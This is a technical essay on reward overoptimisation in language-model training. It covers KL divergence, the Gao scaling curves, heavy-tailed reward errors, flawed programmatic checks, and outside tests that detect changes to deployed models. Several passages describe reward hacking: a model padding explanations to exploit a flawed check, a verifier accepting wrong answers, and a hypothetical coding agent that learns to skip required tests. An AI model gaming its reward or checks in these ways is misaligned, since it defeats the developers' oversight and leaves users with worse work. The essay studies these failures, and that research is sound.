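Many recent runs have no penalty on KL from a reference. In the lecture, Lambert shows the public log of one such run, in which Ai2 applied the algorithm GRPO directly to the base model of OLMo-2-7B. The weight β on the KL penalty in the reward was zero. (The β in Olmo 3's DPO loss is a different parameter.) Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL from the reference rose and then fluctuated. Lambert calls this a healthy shape. *Olmo 3* also reports that KL grew gradually during reinforcement learning without a penalty.

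To see what such a number means, it helps to start with the ordinary case. When there is a penalty with weight β, the policy that best balances reward and divergence is

π*(y) = q(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where q is the reference, r is the reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose A earns a reward of 1, B earns nothing, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. With β = 1, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.73, at a divergence of 0.111 nats. With β = 0.455, the probability is 0.9 and the divergence is 0.368. If training runs to completion, the divergence reflects the developer's choice of how much reward was worth a nat.

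With β = 0, the reference does not influence where training goes. The policy in the example moves towards always choosing A, where the divergence is 0.693 nats, and a lower logged value mainly reflects when the developer stopped training. Once the policy reaches 0.693 nats, further training on the same reward does not change the divergence. The value still correctly measures how far the policy is from the starting checkpoint, but it no longer reflects a chosen trade-off between reward and divergence.

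This may also explain why KL can fluctuate while the reward stays steady. Suppose the reference gives two correct answers a probability of 0.25 each and one wrong answer a probability of 0.5. A policy that chooses equally between the correct answers has a divergence of log 2, or 0.693 nats. A policy that always gives the same correct answer has a divergence of log 4, or 1.386 nats. Both earn the maximum reward, so random variation in training can move the policy between them. Lambert's log doesn't show that this happened in the OLMo-2-7B run, but long mathematical solutions do allow many ways of reaching the same answer.

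Like the RL-Zero models, the OLMo-2-7B run started from a base model, so its KL also includes any change of format.

The kind of reward also matters. Lambert argues that rewards from automatic checks are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models are, because a sum marked correct really is correct. If so, a large KL from training on mathematics is less worrying than the same KL from training on a model of human approval. Automatic checks can still be overoptimised, though. When Ai2 trained a model only to follow precise instructions, its scores on an instruction-following test rose while its AlpacaEval scores fell. Training on a mixture of tasks avoided this, and the mixed run earned a lower training reward in each domain than runs trained on that domain alone.

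Developers have practical reasons for dropping the penalty. Lambert says that when he and his colleagues trained agents to use a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but reduced the reward, so they set it to zero in the final recipe. Developers' attention has shifted to the mismatch between generation and training software, which can destabilise long runs. According to Lambert, the recipes for Moonshot AI's models from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. A developer with such a recipe may never have computed the KL distance plotted in the 2022 curves, and would have to choose a checkpoint as the reference and measure the distance afterwards.

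## What a known KL figure would show about overoptimisation

Suppose a developer reported that its assistant was 10 nats from the fine-tuned model that reinforcement learning started from. A reader who knows the 2022 curves and OpenAI's rule of thumb might conclude that the assistant had reached its peak, and that more training on the same reward would make its answers worse. This conclusion depends on three doubtful assumptions: that 10 nats represents the same amount of optimisation under any training method, that the reader knows where the peak is, and that the assistant's reward goes wrong in the same way as the laboratory reward models.

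### Equal KL and equal optimisation

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n sampling to raise the gold reward, and the gold reward also began to fall at a higher KL. This is probably partly because best-of-n makes one answer more probable relative to another only if it has a higher proxy score, so all of its divergence comes from selecting on the proxy. Reinforcement learning changes weights that affect every answer, and each update starts from the policy the last one produced. Without a penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas KL for best-of-n grows only with log n.

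Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, for two reasons. The first is that a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward. For example, suppose a reference policy uses British spelling in 5% of its answers and the reward model scores both spellings equally. If the policy drifts during training until it always uses British spelling, its KL rises by log 20, or 3.0 nats, but neither the proxy nor the gold reward changes.

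The other reason is that a small, well-targeted change can matter a lot while barely raising KL. If the reference recommends a product in one answer in a million, and training raises this to one in a hundred, the divergence is only 0.08 nats. But a service that gives a million answers a day would go from recommending it once a day to 10,000 times a day. A figure of 10 nats could therefore overstate or understate how much a reward has changed an assistant.

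Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the proxy score instead of KL. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in the proxy score at first to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n, and it later peaked at a higher gold reward. An outsider couldn't use this plot either, because the reward model and the weights are both private.

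*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same dependence on method in algorithms that have no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same log ratios, and tested seven penalty strengths for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. Runs with weak penalties often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

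At the same penalty strength, IPO generally ended at a lower KL than the other two methods and was less prone to overoptimisation. The smallest model reached a much higher KL than the larger ones and began to overoptimise almost immediately. In the 2022 experiments, by contrast, performance peaked at almost the same KL for policies of two different sizes. This may be because a policy trained with DPO also serves as its own reward model, so a smaller policy is also a weaker reward model. These models are small by current standards, and GPT-4's judgements are only a proxy for human ones.

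Rafailov and colleagues also describe a case in which the training data do not determine the KL. A prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. If the reference gives those two answers equal probability, any policy that does the same minimises DPO's loss, however much probability it gives the third. With reference probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, such a policy has a KL of 0.105 nats if it never gives the third answer and nearly 2.3 nats if it almost always does.

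### The position of the peak

Even if every developer used the same method, a reader would need to know where the peak is. With d standing for √KL, the fitted curves peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Squaring these gives the peak in nats:

best-of-n: KL = α²/(4β²)

reinforcement learning: KL = exp(2α/β − 2)

The table shows what 10 nats would mean for some illustrative values of β, with α set to 1.

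| Method | β | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak | Gold reward at 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.1 | 25 | 2.50 | 2.16 |
| Best-of-n | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 1.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 1.34 |

With best-of-n, a policy at 10 nats is well short of its peak if β is 0.1, but if β is 0.25, it is far past the peak and has lost a third of its best gain. With reinforcement learning, changing β from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the peak from 20.1 nats to 7.4, because β is in the exponent of the formula for the peak.

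The reinforcement-learning rows also show that being past the peak can matter very little. The curve is nearly flat just after the peak, so at β = 0.5 a policy at 10 nats has lost only about 1% of its best gold reward. It would not fall back to its starting quality until 54.6 nats. A reader who knew that an assistant was past its peak would therefore still not know whether users would notice the decline.

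The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data, which outsiders don't know for a commercial reward model. Even the developer may never have estimated the coefficients.

Developers can also move the peak by collecting new comparisons partway through training and fitting a new reward model to them. Gao and colleagues work out what their formula implies if training covers the distance d in k equal steps, each with a fresh reward model:

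R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The peak is then at k times the original d, or k² times the original KL. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it moves from 7.4 nats with one reward model to 29.6 with two and 66.5 with three. An assistant at 10 nats would be past its peak with one reward model and far short of it with two or three. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that √KL adds up across rounds. The second assumption fails if a later round undoes part of an earlier one.

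### The amount of preference data

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a simpler rule for how the data affect the result. If K is the KL that a policy may use and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller.

They derive this from a model in which the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a fraction p of all these answers suitable. The gain over the reference then cannot exceed

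σ √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The limit from K follows from best-of-n sampling. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log N) above the average, and choosing it takes about log N nats of KL divergence, so K nats allow a gain of about σ√(2K). The limit from M exists because M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, and in this model the policy learns nothing about any others. About 2pM of the compared answers are suitable for a given prompt, and the policy can at most pick the best of them.

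In the model, p represents how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others. If every answer suits every prompt, so that p = 1, the limit on useful divergence is 7.1 nats with 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats with 300,000. An assistant at 10 nats would be past the limit with 600 comparisons but not with 300,000. If p is 0.01, the limit with 300,000 comparisons falls to 8.7 nats, and the same assistant would be past it. There is no established way to measure p for a commercial assistant.

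The formula gives an upper bound that levels off at the limit instead of falling. Beyond that point extra KL brings no further gain, but whether the answers get worse depends on how the reward model scores answers unlike those in its data. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in line with log(pM), because a faster increase risks overoptimisation.

To test the rule, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons that it had labelled. A fixed model wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers applied best-of-n to these answers for many values of n and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached. With noiseless labels, a line in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy, a line in √M explained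 only 80%, and a line in M explained 57%.

The dependence on M is therefore clearly slow, but its exact form is less certain. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, log M goes from 6.4 to 12.6 and its square root from 2.5 to 3.6. Over such a short range, a plot of one against the other is close to a straight line, so results that fit one form will fit the other almost as well. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the tests couldn't distinguish the two forms. With noisy labels, the fits were looser, at about 95% to 96%. Because the researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, the benefit may come partly from the variety of prompts.

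None of these tests involved training a policy. Besides best-of-n, Aouad and colleagues tried only exponential tilting, which reweights existing answers to imitate ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. By the usual formula, their largest n corresponds to 8.0 nats, below the 10 nats in question. If the rule also applies to trained assistants, a reader would need M as well as K, and developers rarely publish M. For rewards from automatic checks or a language-model judge, as in Olmo 3, M has no obvious counterpart.

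### Heavy-tailed errors

The 2022 curves describe reward models whose errors did moderate damage at moderate KL, but with other kinds of error, a policy with a tiny KL can have an enormous proxy score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as true quality plus an error and considers heavy-tailed errors. The probability that such an error exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential, so extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. The paper proves that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL arbitrarily close to zero.

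Such a policy behaves like the reference almost all the time and occasionally gives an answer with an extreme score. Suppose the reference scores above x with probability 1/x³. A policy that scores above 1,000 on one answer in 100 raises the average score by about 10 or more, at a KL of 0.15 nats. A policy that scores above 1,000,000 on one answer in 100,000 also raises the average by about 10 or more, but its KL is only 0.0003 nats. If the probability instead fell exponentially, as e^(−x), both policies would have a KL of about 10 nats.

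If the error has a heavy tail and true quality does not, nearly all of this gain is error. A reader who saw 0.0003 nats would assume that training had barely begun. The damage is limited, though, because the policy's average quality stays close to the reference's. Kwa and colleagues also point out that such policies are only one way to get a high score, and reinforcement learning might not find them.

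Their own tests suggest that language reward models don't usually have this problem. They scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. Using the best sequence they found in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences and only one reward model, so it can't rule out extreme scores elsewhere.

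Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises quality without limit, so it never peaks. But the gold reward in the 2022 experiments did fall. Kwa and colleagues think this was most likely because error and quality were not independent, although OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

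A proxy's errors can undo the gains from selection if their size depends on quality, even when they are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. In one example, quality is normally distributed, and the proxy makes large errors on answers of middling quality but none on very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then go to middling answers with large upward errors, so selecting for ever higher scores brings average quality back to where it started.

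At the same KL, quality may still be rising, may have peaked, or may never have improved, depending on how the reward model's errors relate to quality. Gao and colleagues add that their curves may not hold for policies capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which the models they studied were not.

### Other divergences

A developer could publish a different divergence. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for the chi-squared (χ²) divergence:

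χ²(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y)² / q(y) − 1

KL depends on the log of the ratio between the two probabilities and χ² depends on the ratio itself, so χ² rises much faster when a policy gives answers that the reference almost never would. In the product recommendation example, where the rate rises from one answer in a million to one in a hundred, KL is 0.08 nats and χ² is about 100.

The χ² divergence also comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards on the reference policy's answers, and measure each reward in units of its standard deviation there. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

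true gain ≥ (1/r) ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) )

For example, if r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 2 and χ² is 4, then the true reward must have risen by at least 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 16 instead, the right-hand side is −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen.

The guarantee is of little use at the distances in this literature. KL is at most log(1 + χ²), so a KL of 10 nats implies a χ² of at least 22,000. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the proxy score would then have to rise by about 65 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement. If the proxy scores were normally distributed under the reference, 10 nats would allow a rise of at most √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations. A published χ² would therefore be most useful for assistants that had moved only slightly from the reference.

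In a language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a χ² penalty during training did slightly better than a KL penalty, but the difference could be chance. The best χ² penalty gave a gold reward of 16.94 and the best KL penalty gave 16.81, while the results with KL varied by 0.27 between random seeds. The reference policy scored 16.37, and a policy trained without any penalty fell to 9.16.

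Laidlaw and colleagues found larger differences in simulations where actions have lasting effects, such as giving insulin to a patient. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose eventually leaves the healthy range. In these simulations, penalising divergence in both the situations the policies reach and their actions worked much better than penalising divergence in actions alone. The two penalties are equivalent for a single chat reply, but the researchers expect them to differ for assistants that use tools or hold long conversations.

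For example, suppose training raises a coding agent's probability of skipping a required test at each step from 1% to 5%. The KL is only 0.04 nats per step, but over 50 steps the chance that the agent skips at least one test rises from 39% to 92%. This increase would be hard to detect from a KL averaged over steps.

Using a different divergence measure doesn't remove the dependence on the reference policy either. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a penalty for moving away from a poor reference policy limits how good the trained policy can become, unless the proxy reward is good. So a low divergence is reassuring only if the reference policy was already satisfactory.

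### Rewards checked by program

Much of the reinforcement learning in recent pipelines uses automatic checks instead of a learned reward model, and these checks don't produce one standard curve. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied such checks on a task where they could compute the true reward exactly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a program had allowed or blocked an action by citing the features of the situation that determined the decision. They trained it for 150 steps against several flawed checks and also scored every answer with the exact check.

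One flawed check tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations with them, and in one case cited eight features when only three mattered. The flawed check's score ended at 0.940, while the true score on new cases fell from 0.731 to 0.667, which is overoptimisation much like that in the 2022 curves.

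Another check tested only whether the model stated the right decision. The model already did so in nearly every answer, so the check's score reached its maximum almost at once and the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. The true score ended at 0.714, within the margin of error of its starting value. A third check couldn't distinguish between certain related features, but this did no harm, and the true score rose above 0.8 in both runs. With the exact check, it reached 0.838 and 0.905.

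Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict these outcomes before training by measuring how often each check ranked the worse of two explanations higher and whether it tended to score explanations too high. When they repeated the experiment with other models and software, the padding check did damage in all ten runs, but the amount varied in ways they couldn't explain. The task is also narrow, so the results show that the type of flaw matters, but not how common each type is in commercial training.

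The outcome can also depend on the starting policy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) simulated a policy learning from a check that accepted some incorrect answers, which the paper calls hacks. When the initial share of hacks was 0.5, the acceptance rate rose and correctness fell throughout training. At 0.3, correctness began to fall only later, and at 0.1 it rose until the experiment ended. A reader would need to know the check's flaws and how often the reference policy already exploited them to locate the KL at which correctness peaks in a run like this.

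### Comparisons within one run

A single KL figure from an undisclosed pipeline supports few conclusions, so outsiders generally lose little by not having it. But most of the problems with interpreting KL come from comparing runs that differ in method, reward, data or reference policy, and all of these can stay fixed within a single run.

KL is informative under those conditions. Gao and colleagues found a separate smooth, predictable curve of gold reward against KL for each method. When they varied the strength of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, the gold reward depended only on the KL the policy had reached, and a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. They caution that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

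A developer can save checkpoints at 4, 8 and 12 nats of KL divergence, ask people to compare their answers, and find roughly where people start to prefer the less trained model. If that happens between 8 and 12 nats, the developer can release the checkpoint at 8 and watch the same range in the next run with that reward model. An outsider who learned that the released assistant was at 8 nats could not tell whether the developer had stopped before or after the peak in human preference, because they would not have the other checkpoints or the human comparisons.

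## Substitutes that outsiders can measure

Outsiders can measure or look up several quantities that seem to track optimisation. A good substitute for KL would have a known baseline, the value for a model that nobody has optimised against a reward. It would rise only when a developer optimised harder, and two assistants with the same value would have undergone the same amount of optimisation. Even KL from a known reference meets only the first of these conditions, because it can rise without any reward and equal values from different pipelines can reflect different amounts of optimisation.

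| Substitute | What zero means | Rises only with reward optimisation? | Comparable across assistants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from behaviour | No difference in the chosen trait | No, any training can change a trait | Only with the same trait, prompts and reference |
| Change between versions | No change since an earlier date | No, new software can cause it | No, the earlier versions differ |
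| Best-of-n from outside | The assistant as deployed | Yes, for the outsider's own reward model | No, the assistants start at different points |
| Disclosed training effort | No reinforcement learning | Mostly, but some effort has no effect | No |
| Proxy score | The reference policy's average score | No, other training can raise it | Only with the same reward model and reference |

### Lower bounds from behaviour

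Suppose 30% of an assistant's answers flatter the user, but only 5% of the reference policy's answers to the same prompts do. These two rates imply a minimum KL divergence. An outsider can sort all answers into flattering and other answers, then compute the divergence between the two pairs of rates:

0.3 × log(0.3/0.05) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.95) = 0.538 − 0.214 = 0.324

The whole-answer KL must be at least 0.32 nats, because it splits into a part between the classes and a part within them:

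KL = Σ P(c) log( P(c) / Q(c) ) + Σ P(c) KL(c)

Here P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of the assistant's and the reference's answers that fall in class c, and KL(c) is the divergence between the two models within that class. The outsider can compute only the first sum, but the second can't be negative, so the first is a lower bound on the full divergence. This is a case of the data processing inequality, which states that processing two distributions in the same way can't move them further apart. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves it for a wider family of divergences.

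The bound misses any change within a class. If the reference has two ways of flattering, each in 2.5% of its answers, and the assistant uses one in 29% of its answers and the other in 1%, the true divergence is at least 0.49 nats, but the bound reaches that figure only if the two ways are counted as separate classes. Finer classes bring the bound closer to the true KL, but the finest grouping has one class for every possible answer, and counting those is impractical.

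Combining traits can also raise the bound. Ten traits with the same rates would give a bound of 3.2 nats if they were independent in both models, but only 0.32 nats if they always occurred together. An outsider who searches many traits for the largest difference needs to check it on fresh answers, since some differences will be due to chance.

A single trait rarely gives a large bound. If all of the assistant's answers were flattering, compared with 5% of the reference's, the bound would be only 3.0 nats. A bound of 10 nats would require a trait that appears in every answer from the assistant and in about one in 22,000 from the reference.

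Sampling error lowers the bound further. Taking the pessimistic end of both 95% confidence intervals reduces it from 0.32 nats to about 0.21 with 1,000 answers from each model, and to 0.06 with 100.

More ingenious ways of using the samples have a general limit. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no method that works for all distributions can reliably guarantee a lower bound above log N nats from N reference samples, even if it knows the policy's exact probabilities. The reason can be seen with a hypothetical second reference that behaves like the real one, except that it copies the assistant once in every N answers on average. A sample of N answers from it has about a 37% chance of containing no copies, and is then indistinguishable from a sample of the real reference. But the assistant's KL from this second reference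 is at most log N, because it gives every answer at least 1/N of the assistant's probability. A method that guaranteed more than log N for the real reference would therefore be wrong too often for the second one.

With 1,000 samples the limit is 6.9 nats. Guaranteeing 10 nats takes about 22,000 samples, and guaranteeing 30 would take about 10¹³. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives the same limit when both models are available only through samples. An outsider with the reference's logprobs could avoid this limit by training an imitator of the assistant and comparing cross-entropies. McAllester and Stratos recommend a similar approach for estimating mutual information, and note that upper bounds on entropy are not subject to this limit.

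All of this assumes that the outsider has answers from the true reference. If the outsider substitutes an open base model, the calculation gives a valid lower bound on the divergence from that model, but the divergence from the true reference may be larger or smaller. Even with the right reference, a rise in flattery from 5% to 30% could come as easily from supervised examples or a teacher model as from a reward.

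### Changes between versions

Without the reference policy, an outsider can still compare an assistant with an earlier version of itself. Where an API returns logprobs, this is very cheap. In logprob tracking, which Chauvin and colleagues developed, the outsider sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the logprobs of the most probable tokens. Since these fluctuate between identical requests, the outsider repeats the request in each of two periods and averages the logprobs for each token. The test statistic is

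S = (1/m) Σ | aᵢ − bᵢ |

where aᵢ and bᵢ are token i's average logprobs in the two periods, and m is the number of different tokens seen. If two tokens go from −0.5 and −1.2 to −0.6 and −1.0, S is (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. When a token is missing from one of the lists, the method fills in the lowest logprob on that list.

To test whether 0.15 could be noise, the outsider pools the responses from both periods, shuffles them into two random groups, and computes S again. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the original.

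Chauvin and colleagues tested logprob tracking on 290 altered versions of five open models. They altered the models by fine-tuning them, adding noise to the weights or deleting some weights. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher statistic than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance. Logprob tracking scored 0.915 overall and could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices.

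They also monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Only three of these affected closed models, including one to Grok 4. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but they had set a high threshold to avoid false alarms and could have missed smaller changes.

The test can't identify the cause of a change. On one endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokeniser. When Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details.

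Chauvin and colleagues suggest that their framework could also measure the size of a change. But S would be a poor guide to KL because it gives rare and common tokens equal weight. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the sum in S grows by 2.3, but that change alone might add only about 0.001 nats to the KL of the reply's first token.

Now that the newest closed models mostly don't return logprobs, tests that need only text are more widely applicable. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. They then estimate a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

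MMD = (similarity within model 1) + (similarity within model 2) − 2 × (similarity between them)

where each similarity is an average over pairs of answers. In the two-answer case, if one model gives A a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.5, the MMD is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. In simulations with about ten answers to each prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as quantisation and watermarking. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models as different from the weights Meta had released.

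Because the MMD is a distance, this method gives some indication of how far apart two models are. Gao, Liang and Guestrin estimated distances among 13 models, five of them closed OpenAI models. They found that Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was 0.03 from Meta's original, about as far as the original was from GPT-3.5 Turbo. So an outsider can compare closed assistants on a common scale, as long as the prompts and answer lengths are the same.

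But that scale isn't KL. In the earlier product-recommendation example, the KL is 0.08 nats, but the MMD between the two models' choices to recommend or not is only 0.0002. The MMD can even be zero for two models that never give the same answer. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. Both words are equally common at each position, so the test finds no difference. The MMD also rises under training that uses no reward. For example, the test could detect supervised fine-tuning on computer code from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles.

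A result of "no difference" also has limits, because the test covers only the sampled answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes using the test on services that resell access to GPT models, where the test flagged one reseller's GPT-5 as different from the official model. The paper cautions that passing the test doesn't certify a service.

Newer text-only tests are much more sensitive, which makes them worse at measuring distance. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses prompts where two tokens tie for most probable. To find them, the test sends each candidate prompt three times at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Near temperature zero, a tiny change to the model breaks the tie. If one token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) rises by 0.01, its probability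 at a temperature of 1 goes from 0.5 to 0.5025, a divergence of about 0.00001 nats. At a temperature of 0.001, the same rise takes the probability from 0.5 to 0.99995.

The method detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. Over 23 days it found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. One of these changes matched Together AI's announcement that it had redirected a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. The test statistic is the total variation distance, which is already 0.5 when a two-way tie breaks and cannot exceed 1, so it has little range left to distinguish a slight adjustment from a new model. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the model's first token.

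The main problem with using any of these tests to measure optimisation is that they start from a released version of the assistant. If a developer optimised an assistant heavily before release and hasn't changed it since, the tests would show no change. Adding up the distances between successive versions wouldn't help, because later changes can reverse earlier ones.

### Extra optimisation from outside

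An outsider can also apply more optimisation to a deployed assistant by using best-of-n sampling with an open reward model. For the best of 16 answers, the usual formula gives a KL of 1.8 nats from the deployed policy. Beirami and colleagues showed that this figure is an upper limit, and it can be far too high for short factual replies. The method uses only finished answers, so the outsider doesn't need logprobs, a reference checkpoint or access to hidden reasoning.

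The outsider can then use human ratings or an automatic check to measure the quality of the selected answers, and plot it against n. One large batch of answers per prompt is enough, because it can be used to estimate the average result for every smaller n, as Gao and colleagues did. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which quality has at most one turning point as n grows. Under those conditions, the curve may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The result also applies when quality is plotted against KL from the starting policy.

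Such a curve shows how much selection by this reward model would improve the assistant's answers, and at what point it would start to make them worse. The location of the peak depends on both the reward model and the assistant. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) uses the same kind of curve to grade reward models, by comparing the true quality of the answers each one picks with that of the best available. If quality falls from the start, the outsider's reward model may be bad at judging this assistant's answers. If the curve is flat, the assistant may already be well optimised for the qualities the reward model favours, or its answers may be too similar for selection to matter.

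The developer's own reward model would give a more informative curve. An immediate fall in quality on that curve would suggest that the assistant was already at or past its peak. But the curve still would not show how many nats of optimisation the assistant had undergone.

The KL from an outsider's sampling also can't simply be added to the KL from training. Suppose a developer trained an assistant to reproduce exactly the results of best-of-16 sampling from its reference policy, at a KL of 1.84 nats. An outsider with the same reward model then takes the best of 4 answers. Each of those is already the best of 16, so the outsider has the best of 64, which is 3.17 nats from the reference. The outsider's sampling produces a KL of 0.64 nats from the deployed policy but increases the KL from the reference by 1.34 nats. Someone who knew only that n was 4 could not tell whether the total KL from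 the reference was 0.64, 3.17 or something much larger.

Even so, best-of-n sampling from outside is the only substitute here that lets an outsider control the amount of optimisation. It is useful for studying how further optimisation would change an assistant. Two assistants sampled at n = 16 have received the same extra selection, though not the same total optimisation.

### Disclosed training effort

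Some developers publish how much training they did. Ai2, for example, reported 750 steps of reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 Think 32B, and 2,300 for an extended run. Developers can also report the compute they used, or the share of it that went to reinforcement learning. The natural zero for these figures is a model that has had no reinforcement learning. But they measure the amount of training, and the same amount can move two models very different distances from their reference policies.

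In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, doubling the number of training steps without a KL penalty led to about four times the KL. With a strong penalty, KL levelled off. After the same number of steps, the 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL than the 1.2-billion-parameter one.

The kind of update can matter even more. When Chauvin and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model, one ordinary step moved its weights about as far as 256 steps of LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. This was supervised training, and distance between weights isn't KL, but the result shows that the number of steps can be a poor measure of how much a model has changed if the training method is unknown.

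A developer would pay even for training steps that have no effect, such as most of those in the experiment where a flawed automatic check already gave nearly every answer full marks.

Another problem with compute is that it depends on the length of the answers. Generating a 20,000-token answer takes at least 67 times as much computation as a 300-token one, but either may give the model only one reward to learn from. A developer who moved from short replies to long reasoning could therefore report far more compute for the same number of rewarded answers.

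Reinforcement learning's share of training compute also depends on how much compute went into pretraining. If pretraining takes 90 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 10, the share is 10%. If the developer repeats the same reinforcement learning on a model whose pretraining took 190 units, the share falls to 5%. A rising share across the industry would be good evidence that developers are investing more in reinforcement learning, but it wouldn't show that their assistants were closer to overoptimisation.

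Training effort is more informative within a single run. For example, scores from the chat judge fell when Ai2 extended its run. The same step counts for another developer's assistant would not support a link between longer training and lower scores.

### Proxy scores

The most direct measure of optimisation against a reward is how much the reward has risen. In the 2022 experiments, the proxy score was a better common scale than KL for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Similarly, Stiennon and colleagues had found that human labellers rated summaries from the two methods about equally when the policies had the same average reward, even though the policies trained with reinforcement learning were further from the supervised model in KL.

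The proxy score is an imperfect substitute for KL. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL, policies trained with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than policies trained without one, but no measurable improvement in gold reward. Plotting gold reward against the proxy score would therefore separate runs that are correctly grouped together when plotted against KL. Gao and colleagues also couldn't find a satisfactory formula for how the proxy score changes with KL.

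A closed assistant's reward model is private, and publishing the assistant's average score wouldn't be enough. A reward model learns only from differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave its training loss unchanged. A score of 7 therefore means nothing on its own. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged 0. An outsider would also need the average score of the unreleased reference policy, though not its weights.

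The size of a unit also varies between reward models. Under the standard loss, a gap of 1 between two answers' scores predicts that a labeller will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Reward models are often over- or underconfident, so Gao and colleagues rescaled theirs against held-out labels before comparing them. Even after this correction, a rise of 2 on a helpfulness reward model isn't equivalent to a rise of 2 on a harmlessness reward model.

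An outsider could score every assistant on the same scale with an open reward model, but a high score might come from a more capable base model or better supervised examples. When the developer's reward comes from automatic checks, a public mathematics or coding test may be quite close to it. But outsiders can't see the reference policy's score, so they can't tell how much training added. An assistant that solves 90% of the problems gained 10 points from training if its reference policy solved 80%, and 60 points if the reference solved 30%.

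## Measurement with the developer's cooperation

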